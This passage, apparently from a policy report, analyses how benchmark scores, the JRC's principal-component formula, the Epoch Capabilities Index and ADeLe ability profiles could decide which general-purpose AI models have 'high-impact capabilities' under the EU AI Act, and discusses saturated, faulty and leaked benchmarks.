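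The same comparison is impossible for biology. OpenAI left both Fable models out of three benchmarks in biology and medicinal chemistry because they refused most of the questions. Officials would need access to less restricted versions to make the comparison. The established benchmarks were also not designed to measure the systemic risks that the Act addresses, according to Prandi, Suriani and colleagues (2025).

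Someone would also have to decide which capabilities belong on the list. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) has a candidate list of fourteen potential sources of systemic risk in its safety chapter, whose drafting Matthias Samwald, Yoshua Bengio and Marietje Schaake chaired. The list includes plainly dangerous capabilities, such as offensive hacking and evading human oversight, but also ordinary features of a useful model, such as using tools and learning new tasks. A test based on all fourteen would therefore come close to measuring general capability again.

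If the list were shorter, requiring a model to match the best performance on every item would make little sense. A model that is very good at hacking is dangerous even if it has no ability in biology. The Code assesses each systemic risk separately, and a risk-capability test should do the same.

Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2026) make a more basic criticism in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*. They see no clear reason to count large-scale manipulation, discrimination or false output as systemic only when it comes from the most advanced models, because many kinds of model can cause these harms. This is a good reason to doubt the lawmakers' choice, but it doesn't determine what Article 3(64) means. The article compares a model with the most advanced models, so all four tests do too.

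The combined-score test, with a margin, is the most workable reading of Article 51(1)(a). It fits both Recital 111 and the definition, which mentions no particular risk. A general-purpose model that has an average overall score but is strong in one dangerous capability is better suited to designation under Article 51(1)(b), where the Commission can examine it individually.

### Why "match" needs a margin

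If two identical copies of the best model were tested on 20 benchmarks, each would make slightly different mistakes, so one would score a little higher on each benchmark by chance. Ignoring ties, the probability that the first copy would beat the second on all 20 is one in 2^20, or about one in a million. Without a margin, a copy of the best model would therefore almost certainly fail a test that required it to match the best model on every capability.

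The size of this error depends mostly on the number of tasks. If a model solves 58% of a benchmark's 200 tasks, the standard error is the square root of 0.58 × 0.42 / 200, or about 3.5 percentage points. For the difference between two such models, it is about 5 points, so the gap has to reach nearly 10 points to be statistically significant at the usual 95% level. Giving both models the same tasks reduces the uncertainty in the difference, because an unusually hard set lowers both scores. Some benchmarks are much smaller. One of OpenAI's newest hacking benchmarks covers only 20 vulnerabilities, and by the same formula Astra's score of 39% has a standard error of about 11 points.

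Scores also differ between testers. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, OpenAI reports 57.9% for Astra and 55.8% for Fable 5.1, a gap of 2.1 points. Artificial Analysis measured 59% and 52%, a gap of 7 points. If a gap of up to five points counted as a match, Fable 5.1 would match Astra in OpenAI's results but not in Artificial Analysis's.

The result can also depend on who has the burden of proof. Suppose a new model scores 50% on a 200-task benchmark and the reference model scores 58%. The gap is too small to rule out chance. A rule that presumes a match until someone shows a real difference would include the new model, while a rule that requires proof of near-equality would exclude it. With 2,000 tasks, the same eight-point gap would be clear evidence of a difference. For models above 10^25 FLOP, the provider has the burden of proof, so a small or noisy benchmark makes it harder for the provider to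 show that its model falls short.

Sampling error sets only a minimum width for the margin. Policymakers have to decide how far behind the most advanced models a model can be and still warrant the same duties, because more testing cannot settle that question.

### A comparison rule already in use

The Code of Practice already uses comparisons between models for a narrower purpose. A company that has signed the Code can do less work on a particular systemic risk if its model is "similarly safe or safer" compared with a safe reference model. The model stays in the legal category, and the company keeps its other duties.

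A safe reference model must meet three conditions. It must either have been on the market before the Code was published on 10 July 2025, or have gone through the full risk assessment, been found acceptable and been reported to the AI Office. The company must know enough about the model, including its architecture, capabilities and safeguards. There must also be no other reasonable grounds to think its risks are unacceptable.

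The new model must then pass three checks of its own:

- the company foresees no materially different way in which the risk could arise;
- on every relevant light-weight benchmark, the model's score is "lower than or equal to (within a negligible margin of error)" that of the reference model;
- the company knows of no other difference, for example in safeguards or architecture, that could be expected to increase the risk materially.

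Published copies of the Code differ in what they require of benchmarks. The PDF from July 2025 calls only for "relevant" ones of at least state-of-the-art quality. The Future of Life Institute's web edition adds that they must measure both general capabilities and capabilities specific to the risk, so a company could not rely on hacking benchmarks alone. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template from a research organisation that evaluates AI models, follows the PDF's shorter wording. The web edition directs readers to an official PDF, so the shorter wording is safer to rely on.

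A model that qualifies does not need independent outside evaluators for that risk, before release or during later monitoring. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, the company may also be excused from publishing summaries of its safety documents. The company must explain to the AI Office how both models meet the conditions. If the reference model later loses its status, the company has six months to find another or complete the work it skipped.

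This method of comparison is more definite than anything in Article 3(64). It specifies one reference model, compares benchmarks separately so that averaging doesn't obscure a high score on one of them, and allows for measurement error. It also seems to prevent a chain of comparisons in which each model qualifies by resembling the one before, because after July 2025 a reference model needs a full risk assessment, and a model that skipped parts of its own assessment would not appear to meet that requirement.

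The Code's rule is hard to apply to the Act's definition because it tests whether a model is no more capable than another, while the definition covers models that match or exceed the most advanced ones. Under the Code, a single clearly higher score can be enough to fail. If the Commission used the same comparison to decide which models stay out of the category, one score above the reference would bring a model in. This would be close to the single-capability test and would also tend to include too many models.

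The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* also gives no figure for a "negligible" margin of error. It allows companies to disregard minor gains in capability that do not materially increase the risk, but tells them to add a "sufficiently wide safety margin" for uncertainty. Companies choose the benchmarks, which must meet requirements for relevance and quality. The rule works best when a company compares a model with its own earlier ones, because it assumes that the company knows those well. To make the comparison with a rival's model, the company would need all the information required for a full assessment, including the parameters, which closed developers do not share.

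The Code defines another comparison much more loosely. It exempts a model from its security commitment if the model's capabilities are "inferior" to those of at least one model that anyone can download, presumably because a thief gains little by stealing a model when a better one is free. That reasoning holds only if the free model is at least as good at everything the thief might want to do, which would require something close to the every-capability test. The Code does not state such a requirement, and it specifies no benchmarks or margin for this exemption. A company whose model is worse than a downloadable one at mathematics but better at hacking could therefore qualify under one reading of "inferior" but not another.

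## How could a set of benchmarks turn the definition into a test?

To apply a combined-score test, a regulator would need a list of benchmarks, a rule for combining the results, and a cutoff score that separates the most advanced models from the rest. *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models* (Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren, 2025) gives a worked example of all three. Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren wrote it for the Commission's Joint Research Centre as members of a pool of 15 outside experts, and the centre published it in October 2025 in a collection of six studies.

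The study does not represent the Commission's position, and its editors ask readers to treat the recommendations as the authors' opinion. Hobbhahn and colleagues also leave open whether their method would be suitable under Article 51. Their data come from early 2025, so the models in the examples below are far behind today's best and only illustrate the method.

### Choosing the benchmarks

Hobbhahn and colleagues propose five criteria for choosing benchmarks. A benchmark should be generally accepted, which a regulator could check by whether it has more than 100 citations or whether leading companies use it to compare their own models. It should measure general ability or add a skill that the rest of the set lacks. It should not be saturated, meaning that the three best models all score within one percentage point of the maximum. Its questions should be public. Finally, running it should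 take, as a rough guide, no more than $1,000 in usage fees and three days of work by one skilled person.

Public questions let every provider test its own model, but they can end up in training data along with their answers. The researchers suggest that the authority could also keep some hidden test questions. The saturation rule is quite lenient. In the study's data, the three best scores on the programming benchmark HumanEval are 97.0%, 95.1% and 93.9%, so HumanEval passes the rule, although the researchers suspect that it no longer separates the leading models.

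They propose six benchmarks:

- MMLU-Pro, multiple-choice questions on many academic subjects, with ten options each;
- GPQA-diamond, 198 science questions that can take an expert more than half an hour each;
- MATH-level-5, the hardest of the five levels in a collection of competition mathematics problems;
- HumanEval, short programming exercises;
- SWE-Bench-verified, which asks a model to repair faults in real software, cut from 500 tasks to 50 to save money;
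- MLE-Bench, which covers machine-learning engineering, in its "lite" version.

The last two are agentic benchmarks, in which a model uses tools and works through a task in many steps. The worked example leaves both out, so its formula measures how well a model answers questions and writes short programs, but not how well it handles longer tasks.

If providers test their own models, Hobbhahn and colleagues want the regulator to publish exact instructions. For the first four benchmarks, the model would reason step by step without seeing example answers, and testers would average three runs on each benchmark except MMLU-Pro, which needs only one. For the agentic benchmarks, the model would get a command line, Python and a tool for editing code. Hobbhahn and colleagues consider this basic harness sufficient because the test only has to show differences between models. That holds if the missing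 tools lower every model's score by about the same amount, but a model built for a better harness would rank too low.

### From four scores to one number

The researchers combine the scores with principal component analysis, a standard way of summarising measurements that tend to rise and fall together. The analysis treats each model as a point whose coordinates are its benchmark scores. If models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on the others, the points form a long, narrow cloud. The direction in which the cloud is longest is called the first principal component, and a model's position along it becomes the model's combined score. The second component is the longest direction at right angles to the first, and so on.

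Hobbhahn and colleagues took the idea from a 2024 paper on observational scaling laws by Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto. Researchers ordinarily find scaling laws by training a series of increasingly large models and recording how performance grows with training compute. Ruan and colleagues instead used benchmark results from existing models. Three components explained 97% of the variation in those results, and the resulting measure of capability rose roughly in line with the logarithm of compute. Hobbhahn and colleagues interpret the first component as general capability. Their test does not use compute, though, so a provider needs only its benchmark scores.

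They ran the four benchmarks on 33 models and filled a few gaps with estimates. For each benchmark they subtracted the average score and divided by the spread, so that a benchmark with widely scattered results would not dominate. They then calculated the first component and rewrote it in terms of the original scores, expressed as fractions between 0 and 1:

Score = 2.60P + 3.27G + 2.30M + 1.98H − 5.25

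Here P is the model's score on MMLU-Pro, G on GPQA-diamond, M on MATH-level-5 and H on HumanEval. The four benchmarks contribute almost equally to the component (23% to 26% each). The weights in the formula differ more because scores on GPQA-diamond vary least between models, so each percentage point there counts for more. The constant makes the component zero for a model with average scores on all four.

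The researchers use GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024, as their reference model. Its score works out as follows.

| Benchmark | GPT-4o's result | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 0.735 | 2.60 | 1.91 |
| GPQA-diamond | 0.439 | 3.27 | 1.44 |
| MATH-level-5 | 0.476 | 2.30 | 1.09 |
| HumanEval | 0.902 | 1.98 | 1.79 |
| Constant | | | −5.25 |
| Total | | | 0.98 |

The study gives 0.993, presumably because it used weights with more decimal places. Any other model would then have high-impact capabilities if it scored at least 0.99.

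Hobbhahn and colleagues also offer a simpler version, a plain average with equal weights or with weights that the authority chooses. In their data, GPT-4o averages 63.8% across the four benchmarks, and the nine models that reach this average are the same nine that reach 0.99 under the formula. A regulator would find the average much easier to explain to a provider or a court, but the full method would be more useful for a set of benchmarks that mixed percentages with other kinds of score.

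### The reference model decides who is covered

Hobbhahn and colleagues build the margin for a match into the choice of reference model. The regulator names a model it considers "on the border of being included or not" and uses that model's score as the threshold, rather than subtracting a margin from the best model's score. This also prevents the chain of matches described earlier, because every model has to reach the same threshold.

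The choice of reference model has a large effect on coverage. The table applies five possible choices to the study's 33 models.

| Reference model | Threshold | Models that reach it | Companies that make them |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 2.79 | 2 | 1 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 2.10 | 4 | 2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1.78 | 6 | 4 |
| GPT-4o | 0.99 | 9 | 5 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.80 | 11 | 6 |

With o1-preview as the reference model, only OpenAI would have had a model in the category. GPT-4o is the first reference model in the table that would bring in five companies, the low end of the 5 to 15 providers that the chairs of the Code's safety chapter expected. The calculation doesn't determine which reference model to use. The researchers call their choice of GPT-4o arbitrary and suggest that o1 or Claude Sonnet 4 would have been more realistic by July 2025. They leave the enforcement authority to decide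 on legal, policy and risk grounds.

A small difference in test results can also decide the outcome for a model near the threshold. The French model Mistral Large scores 0.942, about 0.05 below GPT-4o's level. Divided by the GPQA-diamond weight of 3.27, this gap is 1.6 percentage points on that benchmark. On a single run through the benchmark's 198 questions, Mistral Large would need four more correct answers to pass the threshold. A score of about 43% on 198 questions has a standard error of 3.5 percentage points, more than twice the gap, and the proposed threshold does not account for it.

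A regulator could reduce this problem by putting the threshold in a gap between models. In this data, the widest gap among the leading models is 0.44, between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Flash. A threshold in the middle of that gap would have kept a handful of questions from changing any model's status. This would work only until someone released a model that scored in the gap.

### Screening tiers and six-monthly updates

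Agentic benchmarks are expensive to run, and most models are clearly not among the most advanced. Hobbhahn and colleagues therefore suggest testing in three steps, with cut-offs that they describe as illustrative:

1. A model that scores below 65% on MMLU-Pro is out.
2. A model that scores below 40% on GPQA-diamond and 45% on MATH-level-5 is out.
3. The provider runs the remaining benchmarks and calculates the full score.

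In the study's data, 19 of the 33 models would drop out after the first step. It is unclear whether a model drops out at the second step if it misses only one of the two marks, or whether it has to miss both. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B and Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus each miss one, but neither comes close to GPT-4o's total, so the ambiguity doesn't change the final result here. All nine models that reach 0.99 pass both screening steps.

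A companion study on safety benchmarks, edited by Fernandez Llorca, Eriksson and Gomez (2025), presents a similar sequence, in which the most rigorous and costly safety tests are reserved for models above a capability threshold or intended for high-risk uses.

A faulty test can screen out a capable model. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model released in January 2025, ranks 31st of the 33 models in the study, where it kept running out of tokens before submitting an answer. Its MMLU-Pro score of 49.9% would have ended the assessment at the first step. Yet *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) cites a result of 79.8% for the same model on AIME, an American mathematics competition. Hobbhahn and colleagues acknowledge the fault and warn that there may be others. Screening makes such errors harder to notice because nobody runs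 the later tests that could expose them.

They recommend reviewing the benchmarks, the thresholds and the test instructions every six months. At each review, the threshold should separate the weakest model in the most advanced group from the strongest model outside it. The authority therefore has to decide which models belong to that group before it can set the threshold. It can then use the formula to apply that decision consistently to every other model.

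A six-month cycle would be difficult to combine with the procedure for delegated acts. If each update needed a delegated act, the three months that Parliament and the Council have to object would take up half of every cycle. New benchmarks would also bring new averages and weights, so a score of 0.99 in one edition would have no particular meaning in the next, and the authority would have to test the reference model again. The scale also has an upper limit within each edition. A model with perfect results on all four benchmarks would score 4.90, and OpenAI's o3-mini had already reached 3.11 in early 2025.

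### How stable is the ranking?

Hobbhahn and colleagues tested their method by altering the data and checking how much the ranking changed. They measured the change with Kendall's tau, which compares two rankings pair by pair. It is 1 if every pair of models stays in the same order, 0 if as many pairs switch as stay, and −1 if the whole ranking reverses. With 33 models there are 528 pairs, so a tau of 0.97 means that nine pairs switched.

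| Change to the data | Kendall's tau |
|---|---|
| Random noise, standard deviation 2.5 percentage points | 0.97 |
| Random noise, 5 points | 0.91 |
| Random noise, 10 points | 0.82 |
| One benchmark removed | 0.91 to 0.93 |
| Two benchmarks removed | 0.80 to 0.88 |
| 20 of the 33 models removed | 0.98 |
| 30 of the 33 models removed | 0.81 |

The study reports two values for the largest amount of noise, 0.72 and 0.82, without explanation. Only 0.82 is arithmetically possible for 33 models with no ties.

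In the main text, the researchers call the approach "clearly sufficiently robust for all practical intents and purposes". In the annex, they more cautiously describe the tests as a preliminary proof of concept and ask for a more rigorous analysis. The annex gives the better assessment, because Kendall's tau describes the whole ranking, in which most pairs of models are so far apart that no plausible error could reverse them. The legal category depends only on which models are above one line. Noise of 2.5 points on each benchmark shifts a model's total by about 0.13, and the difference between two models by about 0.18. Mistral Large trails GPT-4o by only 0.05, so it would overtake GPT-4o about 39% of the time, even though tau for the whole ranking stays at 0.97.

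The first component explains 69% of the variation between models, the second 18% and the third 6%. A score based only on the first component therefore leaves out almost a third of the variation. For example, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1-mini both score 93.9% on HumanEval, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 31 points lower on MATH-level-5. The researchers note that earlier studies of this kind found between one and three dominant factors, and that the results depend on the choice of models and benchmarks.

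Some of the 69% may also reflect bad data. The study's table lists Llama 2 7B, a small model from 2023, at 73.3% on MATH-level-5, slightly above o1-preview. Both Llama 2 models have 39.3% on GPQA-diamond, exactly the average of the other 31 models, so that value was probably filled in. These rows seem to have influenced the formula too, since averaging all 33 rows and applying the weights gives 5.24, almost exactly the formula's constant. A regulator who adopted the method would need to repeat the full analysis with clean data before using any of its numbers.

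### One scale for models that took different tests

The Joint Research Centre method needs a result for every model on every benchmark, and its scale resets whenever the set of benchmarks changes. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) avoids both problems. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) developed the approach behind it in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. Google DeepMind, whose models are in the index, funded that paper and employs two of its five authors. According to Epoch AI's *Overview*, the index is nevertheless an independent Epoch product. It currently uses 41 benchmarks, and the code is public.

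The index adapts item response theory, a method from educational testing that can compare students who sat different exams. It gives each model a capability and each benchmark a difficulty on the same scale, as well as a slope that describes how quickly scores rise with capability. The expected score is:

Expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−slope × (capability − difficulty)))

A model's expected score on a benchmark is 50% when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty. The expected score approaches 100% as capability rises further above that difficulty, and 0% as capability falls further below it.

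Suppose two benchmarks, X and Y, both have a slope of 0.1. Model A scores 50% on X and 27% on Y. The formula implies that Y is about ten points harder than X. Model B hasn't been tested on X, but it scores 50% on Y, which puts it about ten points above model A. The formula predicts that B would score about 73% on X. Real results don't fit the formula exactly, so the calculation finds the values that best fit all the results together. It works only if enough models have been tested on several of the same benchmarks.

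Epoch AI's *Methodology* illustrates the slope with two benchmarks of equal difficulty. On ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, a model's expected score rises from 20% to 80% over about 13 ECI points. On WeirdML, which covers unusual machine-learning problems, the same rise takes about 35 points. ARC-AGI is therefore better at separating models close to its difficulty, while WeirdML can distinguish models over a wider range.

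The fit determines only the models' relative positions, so Epoch AI sets the scale by assigning 130 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 to GPT-5. The original version fitted 1,324 scores from 179 models by least squares. The current version uses a Bayesian calculation, which gives each model a range of plausible values as well as a central estimate. Neither version uses a model's release date or training compute.

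The two methods agree fairly well on the six models that appear in both the Joint Research Centre's table and Ho and colleagues' list of notable models. Both rank o3-mini first, followed by o1-mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o. They disagree only on the order of GPT-4o mini and Claude 3 Opus, which are practically tied on Epoch's scale. A simpler item-response calculation on data from *Messier* (2026), a collection of results from individual test attempts by AI agents, ranked 74 models in an order that broadly agreed with the ECI.

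### What the index adds, and where it is weak

A common scale over several years lets a regulator express the margin as time. Epoch AI has found progress of 14 points a year, so a model seven points behind the leader is about six months behind. Ho and colleagues found in late 2025 that the ten best models were all within about four months of one another at the pace they had measured. A regulator can also translate points into practical ability, but only roughly. According to Epoch AI, when the index was launched, a gain of five points corresponded to a doubling of METR's time horizon, which measures how long the tasks a model can complete would take people.

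The published intervals also show when two models' scores are too close to rank them confidently. The index gives OpenAI's o3 a score of 147.1, with a 90% interval from 145.3 to 148.5. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which came out two weeks earlier, scores 144.6, with an interval from 142.6 to 147.3. If o3 were the reference model and no margin were allowed, Gemini 2.5 Pro would fall short on the central estimates, but its interval extends past o3's score. Its status would then depend on who had the burden of proof and what they had to show.

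The two anchor models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, have no interval because their scores are fixed by definition. This would make GPT-5 a convenient reference model, with a threshold of exactly 150. Uncertainty about how capable GPT-5 is compared with other models would remain, because it is part of every other model's interval.

A model's ECI score can change without new tests of that model. Epoch AI recalculates the whole index when new results arrive, and Globaia, a website that charts the scores, warns that earlier scores can shift by a few points. A model could therefore cross a legal threshold because of tests on a competitor's model. A regulator could prevent this by fixing one version of the index for a set period.

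Some of the results come from developers, who may publish only the flattering ones. Epoch's own tests and independent leaderboards reduce this bias but don't remove it. *Frontier Lag* (2026) explains that the index also takes a model's best result on each benchmark across different test settings, so a company that tries more settings has more chances of a high score. Scores also depend on how benchmarks are divided. Ho and colleagues point out that a benchmark split into two similar halves would count almost twice, although the questions would be the same.

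Like the Joint Research Centre's formula, the ECI reduces a model to one number. Ho and colleagues found that this number predicts most benchmark results well, but that Claude models did better than it predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that uses images. They cite an analysis of much the same data that found a second component, named "Claudiness", which combines strong coding with weaker vision and mathematics.

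Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* describes separate scores for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity, which partly address this problem. The cybersecurity score adds 34 benchmarks because the general index contains almost none in that field. A regulator could use it to find a model with an average general score but exceptional hacking skills. However, Epoch scales all three scores to rise at the same overall pace as the general index, so they can't show whether hacking skills are improving faster than other skills.

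### Measuring what a task demands

Both methods so far estimate how hard a benchmark is from models' results on it. Zhou and colleagues, including José Hernández-Orallo, instead rate how demanding each question is. Their method, ADeLe (annotated demand levels), has 18 scales. Eleven cover cognitive abilities such as logical reasoning, and five cover fields of knowledge. The other two cover how unusual a question is and how many simple parts it combines, which can make it harder without requiring more ability or knowledge.

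Each scale has a written rubric, with examples, for rating a question from 0 (no demand) to 5 or more. A question about where someone will look for a marble that was moved while she was away may rate 4 for understanding other minds and 0 for quantitative reasoning. A language model applied the rubrics to 16,108 questions, and the researchers checked a sample of its ratings against human judgement.

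To assess a new model, testers run it on these questions and plot how its success rate falls as the demand on each scale rises. This gives a profile of 18 ability levels. In a four-ability example from Zhou and colleagues, a model with levels 1, 2, 4 and 2 should fail a task that demands 0, 4, 1 and 0, because the task needs level 4 in the second ability and the model has only level 2. Comparing levels this way also shows why the model should fail, which an average benchmark score can't.

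The method suits a legal test mainly because a model's profile does not depend on any other model, so level 3 in logical reasoning means the same thing even as the most advanced models improve. The scale for unusual questions also helps separate ability from memory, since a model is less likely to have seen such questions in training. The researchers tried the method on 15 language models. Knowledge levels depended mostly on model size, while models trained to reason step by step gained in logic, mathematics and understanding other minds. A profile would therefore show a regulator where a smaller reasoning model matches a larger one.

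Another study in the Joint Research Centre's collection, *A Framework for General-Purpose AI Model Categorisation* (Burden, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025), already uses ADeLe to apply a different definition in the AI Act, that of a general-purpose model. The Joint Research Centre attaches the same disclaimer to this study as to the one by Hobbhahn and colleagues. A related paper, *A Framework for the Categorisation of General-Purpose AI Models*, lists four groups of abilities to measure, including comprehension and quantitative reasoning, and combines them into a single measure of generality.

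To apply ADeLe to high-impact capabilities, the authority would still have to measure the leading models, decide which of the 18 scales matter, and set the levels a new model must reach on them to meet the definition. It would then have to raise those levels as the leading models improved, because the Act's definition is relative to them.

The scales may also fail to distinguish between the most advanced models. Although the levels have no upper limit in principle, and Zhou and colleagues say that their scales do not saturate, the rubrics group together all demands of 5 or above. A test can also measure high levels only if it contains hard enough questions. If the best models answered all the hardest ones, testers would need new questions and finer levels to tell those models apart. None of the 18 scales is specifically about hacking or weapons, although the researchers say that regulators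 could add scales of their own.

The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, has indicators that instead compare AI systems with human abilities. According to CADE's *OECD releases framework to evaluate AI capabilities against human skills*, they do this in terms that policymakers can understand. The indicators could help officials explain what a threshold means in practice. On their own, they can't show whether a model matches the most advanced ones, since two models can both exceed a human level and still differ greatly in capability.

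### What each method would give a regulator

| | Joint Research Centre formula | Epoch Capabilities Index | ADeLe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests needed for a new model | Four to six named benchmarks | At least four benchmarks with mid-range scores | 16,108 questions, or a shorter version |
| Result | One score, comparable until the next update | One score with an interval, comparable over years | 18 ability levels |
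| Effect of rivals' new results | None until the next update | Small shifts in the score | None |
| What the authority must choose | The reference model | The size of the margin | The scales and the level on each |

The model in the earlier example used 6 × 10^24 FLOP, so the compute presumption doesn't cover it. With the Joint Research Centre's formula, its provider could run the named benchmarks, do one line of arithmetic and compare the result with a published threshold. With the ECI, the provider would need at least four benchmark results between 10% and 90%, and would then have to wait for Epoch to calculate the score or run the public code itself. With ADeLe, it would learn much more about its model, but nobody has yet set the levels that would count as high-impact.

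The formula is the most practical of the three for providers, and the ECI is better for choosing the threshold. An authority could use both. Every six months, it might name as the reference model the weakest model within seven ECI points (about six months of progress) of the leader. It would then test that model on the named benchmarks and publish the model's score as the threshold. Every provider could calculate its own result, and the threshold would follow the frontier at a known distance. ADeLe profiles and the cybersecurity score would be more useful for designation under Article 51(1)(b).

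The authority would also need some independence from Epoch AI, a private organisation that can change its benchmarks, anchor models or method at any time. Epoch says it may revisit the anchors as new models appear. Before relying on the index, officials would have to keep a fixed copy of the data and code, and be able to reproduce the scores themselves if a provider challenged them.

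## How far can benchmark scores be trusted to decide a legal question?

A provider whose model falls under Article 55 because of a benchmark score has a strong reason to dispute that score before the AI Office and then in court. Some of its objections will be valid, because researchers have found serious faults in widely used benchmarks, including some of the six that Hobbhahn and colleagues proposed for identifying high-impact capabilities. The same model can also score very differently depending on how it is tested.

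### Benchmarks close to their ceiling

The table applies Hobbhahn and colleagues' saturation rule to their six benchmarks. Under this rule, a benchmark is saturated when the three best models are within one percentage point of the maximum.

| Benchmark | Highest scores (%) | Date of the scores | Saturated under the rule? |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 92.4, 91.6, 91.5 | September 2026 | No |
| GPQA-diamond | 96.3, 95.3 | October 2026 | No |
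| SWE-Bench-verified | 97.0, 96.4, 96.2 | September 2026 | No |
| MLE-Bench lite | 90.9, 80.3, 80.3 | early 2026 | No |
| MATH-level-5 | about 98 (GPT-5) | 2025 | Not on this score |
| HumanEval | 97.0, 95.1, 93.9 | early 2025 | Not on these scores |

The September figures come from Vals AI, a company that runs its own model tests, and appear on its *MMLU Pro* and *SWE-bench Verified* pages. The science scores come from Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark*, where GPT-6 Astra leads, followed by Gemini 3.8 Flash. Chan, Chowdhury and colleagues, who published *MLE-Bench* (2024), keep the leaderboard for the machine-learning tasks.

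Based on 2026 scores, four of the six benchmarks therefore remain usable under the rule. The other two are uncertain because their scores are older and GPT-5 was already about a point below the limit on MATH-level-5.

Testers stop using benchmarks much earlier than this. Vals AI no longer runs MMLU-Pro and SWE-bench Verified on new models because it considers both saturated. It did the same with a related set of mathematics problems, on which the top three models scored 96.4%, 96.2% and 96.0%, according to Vals AI's *MATH 500*.

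MMLU-Pro has become too easy to separate Claude Opus 4.1 from GPT-5.4. They score 87.9% and 87.5% on Vals AI's list, where 46 entries lie between 86.0% and 90.2%. Yet Epoch AI puts GPT-5.4 about 12 points ahead on its capabilities index, which is roughly ten months of progress. Adding questions to MMLU-Pro would not help much, since it already has over 12,000 and the sampling error is only about 0.3 points.

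On GPQA-diamond, the one-point gap between Astra and Gemini 3.8 Flash is two questions out of 198. Hobbhahn and colleagues propose a 50-task version of SWE-Bench-verified, which has a similar problem. Each task is worth two points, so in a single run the rule would keep the benchmark until three models had solved all 50 tasks.

As a partial remedy, Hobbhahn and colleagues suggest that if some questions have wrong answer keys, the regulator could lower the ceiling to the highest score a perfect model could reach. A ceiling of 92.5% would be enough to retire MMLU-Pro, but the regulator would have to pay experts to check the questions and show that about 7.5% of them were faulty.

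Scores near the legal threshold would be more useful than scores near the ceiling. OpenAI describes FrontierMath Tier 4 as saturated because Astra scored 98%, but the next best model in its table scored 87.8%, so the benchmark still separates Astra from its rivals. If the regulator's reference model were six months behind the leader, officials would need benchmarks on which models of that level get middling scores, and they would need to replace those benchmarks often. The best score on FrontierMath Tier 4 was about 5% when it launched in July 2025, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026), so a benchmark chosen for its difficulty may last only two or three six-monthly reviews.

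### Faulty and leaked tasks

OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified in 2024 to be a clean benchmark. It had three engineers check each of 1,699 software tasks and kept the best 500. Less than two years later, it stopped reporting scores on the benchmark, for reasons given in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026).

OpenAI audited 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of them:

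- in 35.5%, the tests insisted on details that a correct solution did not need, such as a function name that the task description never mentioned;
- in 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description had not asked for;
- the remaining 5.1% had other faults.

That comes to about 82 faulty tasks, or 16% of the benchmark, even if the 362 tasks outside the audit have no faults. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* reports the group's earlier estimate of 5% to 10%, and Epoch now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

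The second problem was leakage, because the tasks come from public software projects that AI companies also use as training data. OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, for up to 15 turns per task. All three could reproduce the original human fix, or the exact wording of the problem, for at least some tasks. Google's Gemini 3 Flash did so in one case given only the task's identification code.

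These findings make the latest scores hard to interpret. If the 82 faulty tasks were impossible, no model could score above 83.6%. Claude Opus 5 scored 97.0% in Vals AI's test, so it failed only 15 tasks and passed at least 67 of the 82 faulty ones. It may have worked out what the tests required from the habits of each software project, or it may have remembered the original fix, and a regulator could not tell which from the score.

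OpenAI sells a competing product, so it has an interest in which benchmarks people use. Its evidence is still fairly convincing, because it found leaked tasks in its own models too and published examples that others can check. OpenAI recommended switching to a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro. It found leakage there as well, though less often, and none of the models could reproduce a complete fix from memory.

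Keeping benchmark questions private reduces leakage but doesn't remove errors. Epoch AI commissions FrontierMath's problems from mathematicians and keeps most of them private. According to its page *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, its June 2026 revision addressed errors in 42% of all the problems and left 43 in Tier 4, which originally had 50.

Benchmark maintainers may also delay fixing known faults. In one of the 22 competitions in MLE-Bench lite, a data field reveals the answer. In three others, the best score hardly differs from the median. Chan and colleagues list these faults but have postponed fixing them because that would invalidate earlier leaderboard results. The top entry, at 90.9%, is flagged for using leaked answers.

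A regulator would face the same choice midway through a six-month cycle, with legal duties depending on the result. It could avoid most of the difficulty by storing every model's result on each task, not just the totals. If someone proved that a task was faulty, officials could drop it for all models, including the reference model, and recalculate the threshold the same day.

The two common responses to leakage both have drawbacks. One is to keep questions or answers secret. Artificial Analysis (2026) does this for three of the benchmarks in its index and plans to do it for more, to make the results harder for companies to game. But secret questions would prevent providers from testing their own models, and the main advantage of the formula that Hobbhahn and colleagues proposed was that providers could do so. The other response is to use new material. OpenAI worried that Astra had already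 been exposed to the software flaws in older hacking benchmarks, so it built a benchmark from flaws of the previous three months. But new tasks are scarce, and a small benchmark gives a noisy score.

### The software around the model

A harness is the software that supplies a model's tools, memory and instructions during a test, and it can greatly affect the score. A recent example comes from ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark in which a model has to work out the rules of unfamiliar interactive environments. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026), published by ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the benchmark, reports two scores for the model. Astra scored 62.7% in ARC Prize's standard harness and 99.9% in one that used OpenAI's own features for managing what information stays available to the model during a long task.

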